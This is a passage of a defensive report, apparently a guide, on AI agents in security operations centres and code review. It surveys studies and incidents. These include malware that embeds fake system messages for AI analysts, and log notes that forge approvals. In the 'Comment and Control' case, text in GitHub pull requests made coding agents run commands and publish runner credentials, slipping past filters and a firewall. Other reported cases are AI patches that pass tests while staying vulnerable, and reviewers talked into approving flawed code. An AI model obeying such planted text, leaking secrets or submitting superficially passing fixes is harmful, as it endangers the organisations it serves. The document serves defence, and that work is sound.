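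One bad tool would therefore mostly waste SOC analysts' time. An attacker might want that, since a flood of unnecessary cases can hide a real one. The models also gave up and passed connections to analysts more often when the corrupted detector reported higher confidence. One model passed on 1% of connections when the reported confidence was 50%, and 13% when it was 99%. The attacker can choose that number, so the agent's software shouldn't treat it as evidence.

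Zhang's remedy is an independent check, in which ordinary software compares a connection's raw measurements with known examples of each type. The corrupted detectors can't alter this comparison. The software accepts the detectors' majority verdict if the check supports it and the detectors largely agree. Otherwise, it passes the dispute and the result of the check to the model. With three detectors corrupted, accuracy rose to between 84% and 88%. On clean validation traffic, the software passed only 0.4% of connections to the model.

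The remedy benefited from an unusually good check, which on its own classified every test connection correctly. When Zhang mislabelled between 5% and 30% of the known examples, the check's accuracy fell to between 90% and 59%. The system then made mistakes even when all four detectors were right, because it trusted the check over them. Counting the check as one vote among five was safer when at most one detector was corrupted, but worse when two or three were. A SOC should therefore measure how often its check is wrong and consider how many of its tools could fail together, for instance because they rely on the same supplier's data.

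The models could also misread the check. In 307 disputed cases, an earlier version of the system adopted the corrupted answer even though the check supported the correct one. In 88% of those cases, the model's explanation cited the check as support for the corrupted answer. A fixed rule using the same score never adopted a corrupted answer. Zhang recommends stating the result in words, such as "supports this type of attack", instead of giving the model a score to interpret.

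The experiment used open models with at most 14 billion parameters and laboratory traffic from 2017. Larger models may handle disagreement better. But no model can recover the truth from four reports that are all wrong in the same way, so separate evidence is necessary whatever the model's size.

### Malware with messages for AI analysts

Malware authors have begun to include text for language models in their programs. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a program called Skynet that someone uploaded to VirusTotal, a public malware scanning service, in early June 2025. It contained text meant to override the model's instructions and make it report that it had found no malware. Check Point Research tested the code on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and the override failed on both. The program seemed unfinished, and the researchers could only guess why its author had included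 the text.

A year later, SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) described a more elaborate example, a working backdoor for Apple computers that steals browser data and stored passwords and lets its operator run commands. The backdoor contains 38 fake system messages about expired access tokens, insufficient memory, full disks and failed operations. They imitate the format that analysis software might use to pass data to a model. The messages are apparently meant to make an AI agent abandon or refuse the analysis, so that the malware escapes scrutiny without any false claim that it is harmless.

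SentinelLABS attributes the program with high confidence to a North Korea-aligned group, which suggests that the technique has moved beyond experiments. But its researchers examined the code without running it, and they report no test of the messages on an AI agent. VirusTotal's static scanners failed to detect the program, but that isn't evidence that the messages worked, because such scanners look for known patterns and code features.

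SentinelLABS also mentions Hades, a stealer that opens with a fake prompt-injection header, and leaked code from Shai-Hulud, which contains a string meant to stop Claude Code from analysing it. An agent that reviews source code or proposed changes can encounter hostile text in the same way. None of these accounts includes a confirmed case of hostile text getting malware past a company's AI agent, but this is only weak reassurance because a SOC might never find out that its agent had been fooled.

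This kind of attack has succeeded, at least when staged. Nakajima cites a report by the security firm Sygnia in which comments in a malicious script caused an AI to leave the attack out of its summary of the logs.

Given the fake errors in Gaslight, the SOC should send a file to a person if its analysis stops early, and never close the case automatically. Ordinary software can also search a file for text that imitates the agent's own message format. Legitimate programs have little reason to contain such text, so its presence is suspicious.

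### What each defence stops

Marking fields as untrusted takes little effort and helps most against forged authority. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, it cut the share of mislabelled attacks from 68% to 15%. It helped much less against imitated structure, which still spoiled three-quarters of the summaries. The tags are text, so an attacker can copy them into a note. Software can prevent exact copies by replacing the characters that form a tag before the model reads the field, but this doesn't stop notes that simply claim somebody approved the request.

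Filters look for suspicious wording, so attackers can try to avoid using it. Pasquini and colleagues tested three detection systems on their false explanations. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught none of them, and DataSentinel, an academic system, caught 15%. All three checked one line at a time. Karanjai and colleagues got around this kind of check by splitting their text across several entries, which succeeded 76.4% of the time.

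The three detection systems raised no false alarms on clean text, so the SOC can also use them to decide which alerts need an analyst. If one of them flags a record, the SOC can stop the agent from closing that alert and ask an analyst to look at it. A note that fails to deceive the agent would then draw attention to the attack. The SOC should group flagged alerts from the same source so that an attacker can't keep the analysts busy by sending thousands of obvious notes.

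A stronger form of filtering replaces everything an outsider wrote. Pasquini and colleagues built AIOpsShield, which swaps each such value for a neutral name, such as "User#12" for a username the attacker typed. The same value always gets the same name, so the agent can still see that two requests used it. People can still read the original values. None of the attacks worked with this defence in place. On 12 ordinary faults, with three attempts at each, the agent succeeded 17 times with the defence and 18 times without it.

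Removing text written by visitors may lose more useful information in a SOC. An agent repairing a faulty server rarely needs to know what a visitor typed, but an agent investigating SQL injection needs that text as evidence. The SOC can keep some of the information by having ordinary software describe the text before removing it. In the web server example, the agent would learn that the page address matched the SQL injection rule, that the same browser line appeared in three other requests, and that the server returned far more data than usual, but it would never see the note. The agent may then miss an attack that no rule describes, so it should be able to pass such a record to an analyst who can read the original. AIOpsShield also protects only the fields found during setup, and it does not protect against false data from a corrupted tool.

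Fixed output forms have a mixed record. Nakajima measured how often his planted text hid the threat, with 50 trials for each model and request:

| Model | Strict form with listed steps | Brief review |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B | 12% | 96% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 34% |

His slides give the results for the strict form as about 0%, but the figure for gpt-oss-120B was 12%. The strict request also told the agent what signs to look for and asked for reasons and suspicious tasks, so the form may not account for all of the improvement. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, by contrast, forged authority hid 33% of attacks with fixed output and 15% with marked fields alone. Their software restricted the answer after the model had produced it, which could not undo the note's influence. They suggest that the limited choice of answers made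 the model more likely to label doubtful cases "benign", but they did not test this.

It is still sensible to give the agent one tested request instead of letting each analyst write their own. Requiring the agent to fill in a form with specific findings makes it harder for it to skip the investigation. If the form has no free-text fields, it also keeps an attacker's wording out of the summary, but the agent can still enter a wrong verdict.

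Requiring checkable evidence for a verdict deals with false claims more directly. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that the model name the fields that support a verdict of harmless, and that it never recommend inaction without evidence a program can check. If the agent says that a request came from an approved security scan, ordinary software can look up the request's address and time in the company's own schedule of scans. An outsider who writes "approved" in a log can't add an entry to that schedule. Tsegai and colleagues' AIDA system has a similar rule for closing alerts, but a model decides whether the evidence is good enough.

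Pandey and Bhujang did not measure this defence, and Zhang's experiment is the closest thing to a test of it. The evidence also has to be enough to justify closing the alert. If the agent closes an alert because the server rejected the request, a program can confirm the rejection, but the attacker may have got in with a second request a minute later. The SOC should therefore write down what evidence is enough to close each type of alert and send any alert without it to an analyst.

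Restricting what the agent can do limits the harm when other defences fail. In Nakajima's setup, giving the agent an ordinary investigator's role in Velociraptor prevented the attacks that ran commands. Attackers could still make the agent hide the threat or accuse an innocent program, because those attacks require only a false report. Limiting credentials and requiring approval for risky actions work in the same way, and matter most for agents that can change systems.

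A triage agent is dangerous mainly because it can close alerts. A SOC could let it close only alerts whose harmless explanation a program has confirmed, and let it raise the priority of any others. Given the success rates above, the agent should not close an alert about a critical server based on text that an outsider could have written. These limits reduce the time the agent saves, but mainly on the alerts where a mistake would do the most harm.

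### A test with planted hostile records

A SOC can test all of this with records it writes itself, but it first needs to know which fields an outsider can fill. Pasquini and colleagues find these fields by putting a canary, a unique and harmless string, into every input of a public application and then searching the logs for it, including encoded versions. A SOC should also search the agent's query results, since the SIEM may cut or rename fields before they reach the agent. It can repeat the test from an ordinary employee's laptop to find fields that an intruder could fill, such as file names and scheduled tasks.

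The team then copies staged attacks from its miss-rate test and adds hostile text to each copy, changing nothing else. The agent investigates the two versions in separate sessions so that the first doesn't affect the second. Suppose it catches 97 of 100 attacks without the text but misses 15 of those 97 with it. The text has then caused the agent to miss about 15% of the attacks it would otherwise have caught. Without the clean versions, the team couldn't tell these misses from ordinary errors.

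The planted records should cover more than false claims that an alert is harmless:

| Planted record | Result to require |
|---|---|
| Real attack with a forged approval from a colleague | The alert reaches an analyst |
| Real attack with a fake end-of-log marker | The summary names the attack and the affected machine |
| Real attack with a message split across several requests | The alert reaches an analyst |
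| Burst of errors with a false cause and a harmful repair | The agent does not propose the repair |
| Harmless test file with fake system errors | The file goes to a person if the analysis stops |
| Harmless record that accuses a legitimate program | The agent does not try to disable the program |
| False "known harmless" result from a lookup tool | The agent finds other evidence or passes the alert on |

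A few direct overrides are worth including in the tests, but a good result on them proves little. The test texts should use the organisation's names, job titles and log formats, which an attacker could learn from public pages or one stolen account. If a text fails, its writer should get several chances to improve it. The attackers in the studies by Pandey and Bhujang, Pasquini and colleagues, and Zhang did not adapt their texts after failures, so a persistent attacker may succeed more often than those studies found.

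The test has to use the model that the SOC will deploy. Pandey and Bhujang also built a simulated analyst from earlier research, and it predicted that direct overrides would hide 92% of attacks from an undefended classifier, but the real model missed none. A simulation can help find faults in the test software, but it can't show how the deployed model will perform.

During the test, the team should replace every tool that can change a system with one that only records the request. The team should explain any action the agent requests for the hostile copy but not for the clean copy. A person should compare the agent's summaries with a list of known facts, because a summary can omit an attack without calling it harmless. The team can also switch off one defence at a time to see which ones matter. These runs should still include the harmless records, because otherwise a defence that sends everything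 to analysts would look perfect.

The SOC should decide before the test how many successful attacks it will accept. As with the miss rate, even if none of 100 texts manipulates the agent, the true success rate could still be about 3%, and the result applies only to texts like those in the test. For actions such as disabling an administrator's account, one successful attack is reason enough to withdraw the agent's permission until the team has fixed the cause.

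The last step is to send a few texts through the real public server during the trial on live alerts, before the agent can close any alerts. This shows whether the text survives the whole route from request to agent. The team should tell the analysts on duty where to find the list of planted records, but keep that list out of the agent's reach. Afterwards, it should remove the records from the agent's searches and delete any lessons the agent saved from them. Otherwise, the test could leave false information in the agent's memory.

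## Using AI agents to review and patch code

A code review agent may read far more attacker-written text than a triage agent does when an attacker plants a few lines in a log. The attacker can write both the code under review and the explanation of why it is safe.

Programmers usually propose a change as a pull request, which contains the changed lines, a title, a description and a discussion. On the code-hosting site GitHub, opening a pull request can start a job in GitHub Actions, the site's automation service. The job runs on a temporary computer called a runner, which downloads the code, tests it and can start an AI agent. The agent posts its findings as comments, and a maintainer decides whether to merge the change into the product. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) cites a PullFlow report that about one in seven pull requests involved AI review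 by late 2025.

An agent reviewing a code change may read the changed lines, the rest of the program, comments inside the code, earlier reviews and web pages. Some teams also give it reports from a static analyser, which is software that looks for flaws in code without running it. If the project accepts public contributions, outsiders can write the change's title, description, comments and code.

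The runner also holds secrets. Anthropic's *Claude Code Security Review*, a ready-made review job, needs a key for paid access to the model and a token that lets the job comment on the pull request. In the sample settings, the token can read the code but not change it. Other jobs hold more powerful secrets, such as the password for releasing new versions to customers.

This arrangement creates two risks. Misleading context may persuade the agent to pass flawed code, or an attacker may use the agent to steal the runner's secrets. The agent could still approve a dangerous change if the job had no secrets, and could still leak a key even if it judged code perfectly.

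### False assurances and false alarms

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested how models respond when an analyser's report is wrong. They used 916 pairs of functions from open-source C and C++ projects. One function in each pair had a known flaw and the other had the fix. Eleven model configurations from four vendors carried out 16,572 audits, in which the notes accompanying the code varied while the code stayed the same.

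Some notes falsely stated that a missing safety check was present. For example, one stated that line 12 tested a number before the program used it, but line 12 contained no such test. Other notes falsely stated that a fixed function still lacked its check. A model could disprove most of these claims by reading the function.

Liu and Gao compared each false note with true notes about the same operations. With false assurances, the model deepseek-chat found 64% of the flaws instead of 75%. Four of the seven other models they tested lost 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce any model's accuracy, and they helped deepseek-chat, which correctly cleared 79% of the fixed functions instead of 67%.

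During the audit, Deepseek-chat disputed the false alarm in 80% of its answers but the false assurance in only 28%. When the researchers asked it in a separate request to check each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances, so it could usually find the error but often didn't look for it during the audit. A plausible explanation is that an alarm leads the model to look for the supposedly missing check, which it then finds, while an assurance gives it a reason to look elsewhere.

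True notes raised accuracy by only two points, which could be due to chance. Adding an analyser's assurances to the agent's context may therefore help little and create a new way for it to miss flaws. But the study covers single functions without the rest of the program, and the researchers wrote the false notes themselves. The effect also varied between samples. With false assurances, a model called qwen-plus lost almost no accuracy on the first set of functions but 11 points on another.

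Instructions did not reliably fix the problem. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 64% to 82% on the first set, but only from 38% to 45% on a second set, and the smaller gain could be chance. The better method was to check each claim in a separate request and then show the auditing model which claims the code contradicted. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection rate under false assurances from 54% to 66%. The gain for qwen-plus was half as large and could be chance.

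The separate check doubles the number of requests, and deepseek-chat rejected 45% of the analyser's true concerns. A team can use the check to test assurances, but shouldn't use it to dismiss warnings.

### Why studies of misleading context disagree

Liu and Gao survey several studies in which text around the code changed a model's verdict. In one, by Shahriar and colleagues, all eight models were susceptible to cues such as the author's identity or an earlier "safe" verdict. In another, comments with invented safety claims helped flawed code escape detection. Thornton, by contrast, found that adversarial comments had no significant effect on frontier models in a benchmark of 100 samples.

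The experiments by Alexopoulos and colleagues help explain the disagreement. They gave six models 247 files with known flaws and 250 files in which developers had fixed the flaw. One request was neutral, while another asserted that the code did not contain that type of flaw. The table shows how often four of the models flagged a file:

| Model | Flawed files, neutral request | Flawed files, request says safe | Fixed files, neutral request |
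|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% |

The choice of model clearly matters. Claude Opus 4.5 lost seven points, which was not statistically significant even with 247 files, so a test with 100 samples could easily miss a drop of that size. Liu and Gao's own results have the same problem. A six-point drop for deepseek-chat on 141 functions was not significant, but an eight-point drop on 290 functions pooled from three sets was.

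The last column shows that, with a neutral request, the models flagged nearly every file, fixed or not. Some of those flags may point to other real flaws, but the models also gave the wrong reason for most of their correct verdicts on flawed files. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the six, did so for 46% of them. A test that counts only missed flaws can make a model that flags everything seem immune to misleading text, even though its warnings are nearly useless to a maintainer.

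The description of a pull request can affect whether an AI reviewer catches a security flaw. Alexopoulos and colleagues tried to reintroduce 33 known flaws into copies of 20 real projects. The pull requests were reviewed by Claude Code and CodeRabbit, which those projects rely on. Descriptions based on stock phrases mostly failed, and some made the reviewer more likely to flag the change. The researchers then tested each pull request on a private copy of the reviewer and revised the description after every rejection, which got 32 of the 33 flaws through. One description contained a false mathematical proof that the change was harmless, and the reviewer rated the change's security 10 out of 10.

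Thornton's result may therefore hold for the comments he tested, but it does not show that frontier models resist a patient attacker, who can rehearse as often as necessary before the project's reviewer gets one chance to notice the flaw. In this experiment, removing the titles, descriptions and commit messages (the notes that programmers save with each change) was enough for the tools to detect the flaw again in every affected case.

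### How "Comment and Control" exposed pipeline secrets

In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, published an attack that works whatever the agent concludes about the code. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) describes how outsiders' text on GitHub made three vendors' agents reveal secrets from their runners. The name is a play on "command and control", the channel through which attackers direct a hacked computer, because GitHub carries both the attacker's orders and the stolen data.

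One of the three agents was a security reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review. Text in a pull request's title got it to run commands and publish the runner's credentials as if they were a security finding. Google's Gemini CLI Action, which handles routine coding tasks, posted its own API key in a public comment. The attack on GitHub's Copilot Agent required someone to assign the agent the attacker's issue (a bug report or request). But GitHub's web page hides the part of the issue that contained the instructions, so that person would have seen only a harmless request.

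GitHub had added three safeguards to Copilot's runner: a filter that removed secrets from the agent's commands, a scan for secrets in its output and a firewall. Guan got past all three. The firewall, for instance, had to let the agent send code to GitHub, and the stolen credentials went out the same way.

The agents were confused deputies, meaning they used the project's credentials to carry out a stranger's request. Guan's post reports demonstrations, not thefts by criminals, and the attack does not work on every project. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from pull requests that outsiders send from their own copies of a project. But according to OODA Loop's *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*, most AI agent integrations need a different setting that makes secrets available. Collaborators and people who can comment may also be able to reach an agent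 that has access to secrets.

All three companies confirmed the findings, as SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports. Their responses differed:

| Company | Response | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Rated the flaw critical, at 9.4 out of 10, blocked one command and added a warning to its documentation | $100 |
| Google | Added instructions to the agent's prompt | $1,337 |
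| GitHub | First closed the report as a known issue, then reopened it and called the cause an architectural limitation | $500 |

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, none of the companies (including Microsoft, which owns GitHub) published an advisory or requested a number in the public catalogue of flaws. A team that relied on such notices to decide when to update its tools would have received none.

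Anthropic's documentation now says the review job "is not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and should review only trusted pull requests. It recommends a setting that stops the job from running on an outside contributor's pull request until a maintainer approves. Limiting reviews to trusted pull requests excludes the contributions that most need a security review. Trusting the contributor is also an imperfect safeguard, since a trusted maintainer planted the backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool.

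Guan objects that the agents still had powerful tools and secrets on the machine that processed strangers' text. Blocking one command does little when another gives the same result, so he recommends permitting only a short list of tools and secrets. GitHub's plans partly address this. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* reports that GitHub's security roadmap, published in March, includes narrower access to secrets and a firewall for outgoing traffic.

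Other researchers soon found similar weaknesses. At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, the security firm Novee presented flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that an attacker could exploit with a single GitHub issue (Underhill, 2026, *Black Hat 2026*). SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* says that hidden instructions could make Claude Code run an attacker's code on the runner, which might expose tokens and let the attacker change the project. The flaw in Google's Gemini CLI received the maximum severity score of 10. These flaws are further evidence that vendors can't solve the problem by blocking one phrase or command at a time.

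The problem extends beyond a few products. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, examined 1,033 AI-assisted actions and built a tool that traces strangers' text from GitHub into an agent's prompt. The tool also traces the agent's answer, because a later step in the job may act on it. Removing the agent's tools is therefore not enough to prevent an attack if another program runs whatever the agent writes.

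### A patch that passes its tests

An agent that writes patches can do harm without any attacker. Suppose a shop's website lets customers look up their orders by surname and year. The program builds its database query by joining pieces of text:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = '" + surname + "' AND year = " + year
```

Somebody reports an SQL injection flaw. By typing a quotation mark in the surname box, an attacker can end the surname early and add a command of their own. An agent fixes this by deleting quotation marks before the program builds the query:

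```python
surname = surname.replace("'", "")
```

The team tests the patch. A search for Smith in 2025 still returns Smith's orders, and the attack from the report no longer works, so the patch looks finished.

The patch removes apostrophes, which SQL uses as quotation marks, from the input. This doesn't protect the year, because the query has no quotation marks around it and an attacker doesn't need one to change the query. If they enter `2025 OR 1=1` as the year, the condition is true for every row and the site returns every customer's orders. The patch also turns O'Brien into OBrien. A customer with that name used to get an error because the apostrophe broke the query, but now the search runs and finds none of their orders.

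A better patch keeps the command separate from what the visitor typed:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE surname = ? AND year = ?", (surname, year))
```

The database now treats everything in either box as a value, so O'Brien's search works and the attacker's text is only an unusual value for the year. An agent could have written this version, but the team's tests gave the agent no reason to prefer it.

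People also write incomplete patches. *VulnRepairEval* (2025) cites a flaw in PyYAML, a Python library for reading settings files, that developers only partly fixed in 2020 and that later let attackers run code. But an agent can produce incomplete patches much faster than a person can review them.

### How often AI-written patches fail

Several studies have found that AI tools often fail to patch security flaws, though success rates depend heavily on the tool and the test. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) cites earlier work in which automated tools produced a testable patch for only about 20% of real flaws. About 44% of those patches fixed the flaw without breaking anything, so the tools successfully patched roughly 9% of all the flaws.

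*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined patches for programs that contain a language model. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the tests of normal function, but not both. Many patches only blocked particular words in database commands, or cleaned up web content on one route through the program but left another open. The shop's patch has the same weakness, because it removes one character from one box.

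The failures that matter most to a maintainer are the ones that tests miss. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 repair attempts by seven agent frameworks, all using GPT-4o-mini. It describes patches that passed their checks but left out a necessary protection, applied only part of one or added a new flaw. Some frameworks used a second model as a reviewer, but those reviewers did not stop the confirmed failures. A second agent's approval is therefore weak evidence that a patch is safe, especially if both agents use the same model and see the same tests.

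Ordinary bug fixes can introduce security flaws too. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025) compared AI-written fixes with the developers' own for the same issues. Llama 3.3 added 135 flaws that the researchers confirmed by hand, while the developers added 12. All four agent frameworks in the study also introduced some. The most consistent warning sign in the code was the number of files a patch changed. A team can count these automatically to decide which patches need a closer look.

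An attacker can make these failures more likely without submitting any code, by misleading the project's own agent about the bug. In *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) wrote bug reports that described real problems but steered the agent towards an unsafe repair. In the most vulnerable setup, up to 91% of the patches that worked correctly contained a security flaw, compared with less than 20% for the baseline methods.

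Newer models probably write better patches than Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o-mini. The systems in DARPA's contest patched most of the planted flaws they found, but the organisers had tests ready to check those repairs. A company fixing its own software has to write its own tests.

### Checks to require before a merge

The first review should cover the code alone. Ordinary software can remove the title, description, commit messages and code comments before the agent sees the change. But true information about the code can help the agent find flaws. In Liu and Gao's test, when the analyser's notes were true, deleting all of its assurances cut the detection of flaws by 10 points. A second review can therefore include the claims from the removed text, once each has been checked against the code in a separate request. Any warning from the first review should stay open until a person closes it, so that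 a persuasive description can't cancel it.

The job that runs the agent should hold no secrets. A service outside the runner can keep the model's API key and forward the agent's requests, with a limit on spending. The agent writes its findings to a file. A second job, which has permission to comment but runs no agent, posts them as plain text. That job should check the findings for anything that looks like a credential before posting them, and should never run them as commands.

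Secrets can get into a job by accident. *GitInject* (2026) points out that GitHub's standard step for downloading the code saves the repository's token in a file that an agent may be able to read. The setting `persist-credentials: false` prevents this. The paper also recommends letting only members or owners start an agent by mentioning it in a comment. A team can check the setup by putting a fake key where a real one would be and confirming the agent can't read it.

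Each security patch needs a test that reproduces the flaw. Its attack should succeed against the old version and fail against the new one, since an attack that never worked can't show that the patch fixed the flaw. Someone other than the patch's author should write the test, whether that author is a person or an agent, and the patching agent must not be able to edit it. The test should also try variations, which for the shop means attacking both boxes and searching for customers with unusual names. The team then runs the existing tests to see whether the patch has broken anything else.

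Finally, every merge needs a named owner who is responsible for it. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code already makes users responsible for reviewing the code and commands the tool proposes. A team can configure the repository to block a merge until the owner approves the exact version that the tests covered, so that nobody can change the patch afterwards. The owner should be able to explain why the old code was vulnerable and why the new code isn't. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the owner may reasonably merge a partial fix, but should keep the report open until the rest is done.

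## Reviewing the agent's decisions

The owner's name on a merge or an analyst's sign-off on a closed alert shows who approved the decision, but not how carefully they checked it. A person can review every decision an agent makes and still catch few of its errors, so an organisation has to test its reviewers as well as its agent.

### Why people may check very little

Many teams receive more alerts than they can read. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) gives a second-hand figure from a global study, in which SOC teams received 4,484 alerts a day. At two minutes per alert, reading them all would take 19 analysts a full eight-hour shift. An agent can get through such a queue, but if people then have to check every verdict, the SOC needs the 19 analysts again.

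Wrong closures can also be very rare. Suppose one alert in 10,000 is a real attack, and the agent wrongly closes 3% of attacks and correctly closes 90% of false alarms. An analyst who rereads 100 closed alerts every working day would find a real attack about once every 12 years. After months of finding nothing, an analyst can struggle to read the next alert as a possible attack.

An analyst can usually accept the agent's verdict with a click, but to overturn it they have to run searches and write a new report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. According to the report, the strength of automation bias also seems to depend on the task, the interface and who is accountable. A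 SOC controls the last two.

People who work in SOCs are aware of the problem. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 of them from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026, and asked each to rate five risks of language models: over-reliance, hallucination (invented facts), bias, leaked data and performance that worsens over time. Over-reliance got the highest rating in almost every interview, mainly because it could let a real attack through.

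A few participants admitted that they don't always verify a model's output. They blamed inexperience, heavy workloads, exhaustion and explanations that sound logical even when they are wrong. They also said that analysts feel less responsible for a decision when they share it with an AI system. One SOC manager expected reviewing to decline gradually. After the tool had worked well for a while, people would skip one review because it was easier, then another, until the model was making most of the decisions without anyone noticing.

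Many of the same participants were still keen to adopt language models because they felt they had to keep up with attackers and competitors. Most insisted on keeping a person in the loop, even though they expected this safeguard to weaken with use. The researchers collected opinions in interviews rather than measuring errors, and they chose the five risks themselves. They also recruited only people who had used language models, so sceptics may be underrepresented.

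### How people respond to wrong advice

Bono's phishing trial is the closest thing to a direct test on security staff. Analysts who saw a false "harmless" verdict from the agent missed 46% of malicious emails, compared with 17% for unaided analysts. Bono also planted false "malicious" verdicts on harmless emails. Analysts who saw these wrongly called the emails malicious 54% of the time, compared with 48% for unaided analysts, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The analysts seem to have checked emails less well when the agent called them harmless, but about as well as they would have unaided when it called them malicious.

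The analysts had some reason to trust the agent's "not malicious" verdicts, since Bono had told them that about 95% were correct. When the agent correctly judged an email harmless, 86% of the analysts who saw the verdict agreed, while only 65% of unaided analysts reached the same answer. But the same trust also led them to accept the rare wrong verdict.

The trial covered only phishing, and each analyst saw only one false "harmless" verdict. Bono's team had attached a plausible explanation to it, taken from a similar harmless email. The suspected threats were at the front of the queue, so the misjudged email came among a long run of harmless ones, which may account for part of the difference.

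*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) studied how the form of an explanation affects alert triage. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 simulated alerts with an AI recommendation. Their accuracy was 65% when they saw only the AI's confidence, 71% with a short written explanation, 78% when they could see which facts would have changed the recommendation, and 82% with a confidence bar and an explanation they could choose to open. People read the written explanations fastest, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically.

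Rajhans, who works for the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that 24 participants are too few for firm conclusions. The results also don't separate out the alerts the AI got wrong, so they can't show how often each kind of explanation misled people. Liu and Gao cite earlier research that may explain the pattern. That research found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is much easier than working it out alone, but can increase it otherwise.

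A confidence score can mislead even when it is accurate. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, calculate when an analyst should pass an alert on:

*Pass it on if the chance of an attack is at least: cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack).*

If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the analyst should pass on any alert with more than a 1 in 11 (about 9%) chance of being an attack. An alert labelled "80% likely to be harmless" has a 20% chance of being an attack, so the analyst should pass it on, even though the display seems to favour closing it. Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated analysts who mistakenly close such alerts, but did not test real people. They note that there are few studies of how such displays affect real analysts.

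Experiments outside security mostly found smaller effects. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) estimated that 8.3% of cadets at West Point, the US military academy, followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks, compared with 18.2% of the general public. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged tissue samples, saw an AI's estimate and could then change their answer. They changed a correct judgment to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The rate for wrong advice alone would be higher, because the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right. The AI helped the experts correct their own mistake in another 29 assessments. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

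Some evidence also counts against a general tendency to defer to AI. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for automation bias was weaker when experts did tasks from their own work, perhaps because participants in many other studies had little reason to check the answers. Results from online volunteers may therefore not apply to a SOC. But Bono's participants were professional analysts with a financial reward for accuracy, and many still missed the planted email.

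The direct evidence is thin because most of it comes from one vendor's trial with one type of alert. Thurner and colleagues call for an experiment in which junior and senior analysts triage alerts under time pressure, with and without a model's help. Until someone runs it, a SOC shouldn't assume either that its own analysts would miss 46% of wrong closures or that they would catch most of them.

### Requests that people approve by habit

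An agent that changes systems may ask a person for permission many times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that frequent requests lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

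A test with dangerous commands gives better evidence. Hyrax reports that Anthropic's human testers caught only 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic had an interest in the comparison because it used the results to support its own automatic classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The test was also about coding, and security staff might be more careful.

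Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. Plans and individual commands differ in many ways, but the gap in rejection rates suggests that people do read some requests. A SOC can therefore ask an analyst to approve a whole containment plan, with its targets and limits, instead of 30 separate commands. The request to disable an administrator's account is then less likely to arrive after 50 harmless ones.

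### What six analysts did with an agent's reports

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed record of how analysts use an agent's work. It describes 14 months of fieldwork in the SOC of a large university, led by researchers at the University of South Florida. Two doctoral students joined the SOC as tier 1 analysts, learned the work and built an agent called the Companion. The agent reads the ticket for an alert, searches logs and outside services, and drafts a closing report with a verdict and a recommended action. It runs on the SOC's own hardware and cannot change any system.

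For the last four months, the researchers offered the Companion to experienced colleagues, who decided when to use it. The study covers 108 tickets from late April to the end of July 2026. Six analysts worked on them, and three of those analysts handled 100 of the 108.

The researchers compared each draft with the report that the analyst filed. The median similarity was 96.7%, though even a report that an analyst wrote from scratch scored about 50% if it named the same addresses and machines. Analysts filed the text of 35 drafts unchanged, used part of 63 and rejected 10. They sent the Companion a follow-up message on only 17 tickets.

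Analysts changed the conclusions more often than these figures suggest. The following counts can be worked out from the paper:

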